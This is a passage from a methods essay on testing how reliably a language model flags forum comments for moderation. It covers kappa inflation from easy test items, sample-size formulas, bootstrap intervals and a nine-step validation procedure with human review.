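An operator should therefore test its current procedure on the same items with the same statistic. If the model clearly does better, it makes sense to use it for reversible decisions even below the minimum, and to publish both results. The moderators have to work separately during the test. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement is deceptively high when coders discuss the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus.

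Disciplinary decisions should remain an exception, made by people rather than a model. A human panel can hear the accused person, ask for missing facts and explain its decision, and a reliability coefficient doesn't measure any of this. A single model also repeats the same mistake for everyone it judges, while different supervisors make different mistakes. Human inconsistency is a good reason to improve disciplinary hearings, but it doesn't show that a model's verdict could replace them.

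The objection about easy items is correct but incomplete. Suppose a test set has 950 comments that the model never flags and 50 that it flags 60% of the time. Kappa between two runs is 0.59, and 40% of the flags from one run don't recur in the next. If the operator adds 100 violent threats that the model always flags, kappa rises to about 0.90 and the share of flags that don't recur falls to 9%. The judge hasn't changed, and two runs still disagree on 48% of the 50 borderline comments on average.

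An operator can therefore improve both headline figures by adding clear threats to the test set. Hayes and Krippendorff's requirement that test items be a random sample of the material in question, or close to it, would partly prevent this. The operator should also report pair disagreement separately for items near the cutoff, since adding clear threats can't improve that figure. The policing workshop similarly recommends testing models on edge cases and weighting errors by the harm they do. One participant remarked that the wrong 5% of a 95% accurate transcript could include a confession.

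### A validation procedure

Rerunning a model on one prompt is only the start of validating it. Krippendorff ranks three kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: *stability*, whether one coder repeats the same answers; *replicability*, whether different coders following the same instructions reach the same answers; and *accuracy*, whether the answers agree with a trusted standard. Reruns test stability, and changing the wording or the model comes closer to testing replicability.

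The size of the test depends on how rare violations are. For two sets of verdicts, the sample sizes in the ATLAS.ti manual follow this formula, where α is the minimum acceptable value, p is the share of items in the category and z is 1.65 for a significance level of 0.05:

N = 2z² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − α)) − α]

For four equally common categories and a minimum reliability of 0.80, the formula gives a sample of 139 items. If a model flags only 5% of comments, the sample rises to about 560 for the same minimum and about 1,100 for a minimum of 0.90.

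1. Write down the use, the rule, the cut, the statistic and the minimum before collecting any verdicts. Decide what will happen to comments near the cut and to replies with no readable verdict.

2. Draw about 1,100 comments at random from recent traffic. Collect another 200 or so close to the cut, and keep their results separate. To measure the re-flag failure rate, add about 400 comments from the flagged ones, which is enough to estimate a 10% rate to within three percentage points.

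3. Write at least three versions of the prompt that express the same rule, and have two people who know the rule confirm that they are equivalent.

4. Have the model judge every comment three times with each version, with caching off. With three versions, the 1,300 comments in the first two groups need 11,700 calls. Record the model version, date and settings, and count the unusable replies. For disciplinary uses, repeat the test with several other models.

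5. Divide the variance among comments, wordings, models and runs, and calculate the statistic for the intended use. Give pair disagreement and the standard error for the comments near the cut.

6. Calculate a confidence interval, and pass the model only if the whole interval is on the right side of the minimum. González-Bustamante applied this rule to repeated toxicity labels, by checking whether the lower limit of alpha was above 0.80. A *bootstrap* provides the interval by redrawing the sample thousands of times and recalculating the statistic. Hayes and Krippendorff redraw pairs of judgments. With many verdicts per comment, it is safer to redraw whole comments, because verdicts on the same comment aren't independent.

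7. Have people label a random part of the sample without seeing the model's verdicts or consulting one another. Compare the model's errors across features that shouldn't matter, such as length, dialect and the word "you", and edit some comments to change only that feature. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, offer a tool that generates stress tests for any combination of model and rubric. They built it for models that grade AI output, so a forum would have to check that the generated cases make sense for its own rules.

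8. Try the whole procedure, including the human reviewers, on low-stakes cases before using it on serious ones. Slip in some comments with a deliberately wrong model verdict to see whether the reviewers notice.

9. Publish the counts of repeated and unrepeated flags with the coefficient, and repeat the test when the rule, the prompt or the model version changes. If the model no longer meets the minimum, send its flags to people until it does.
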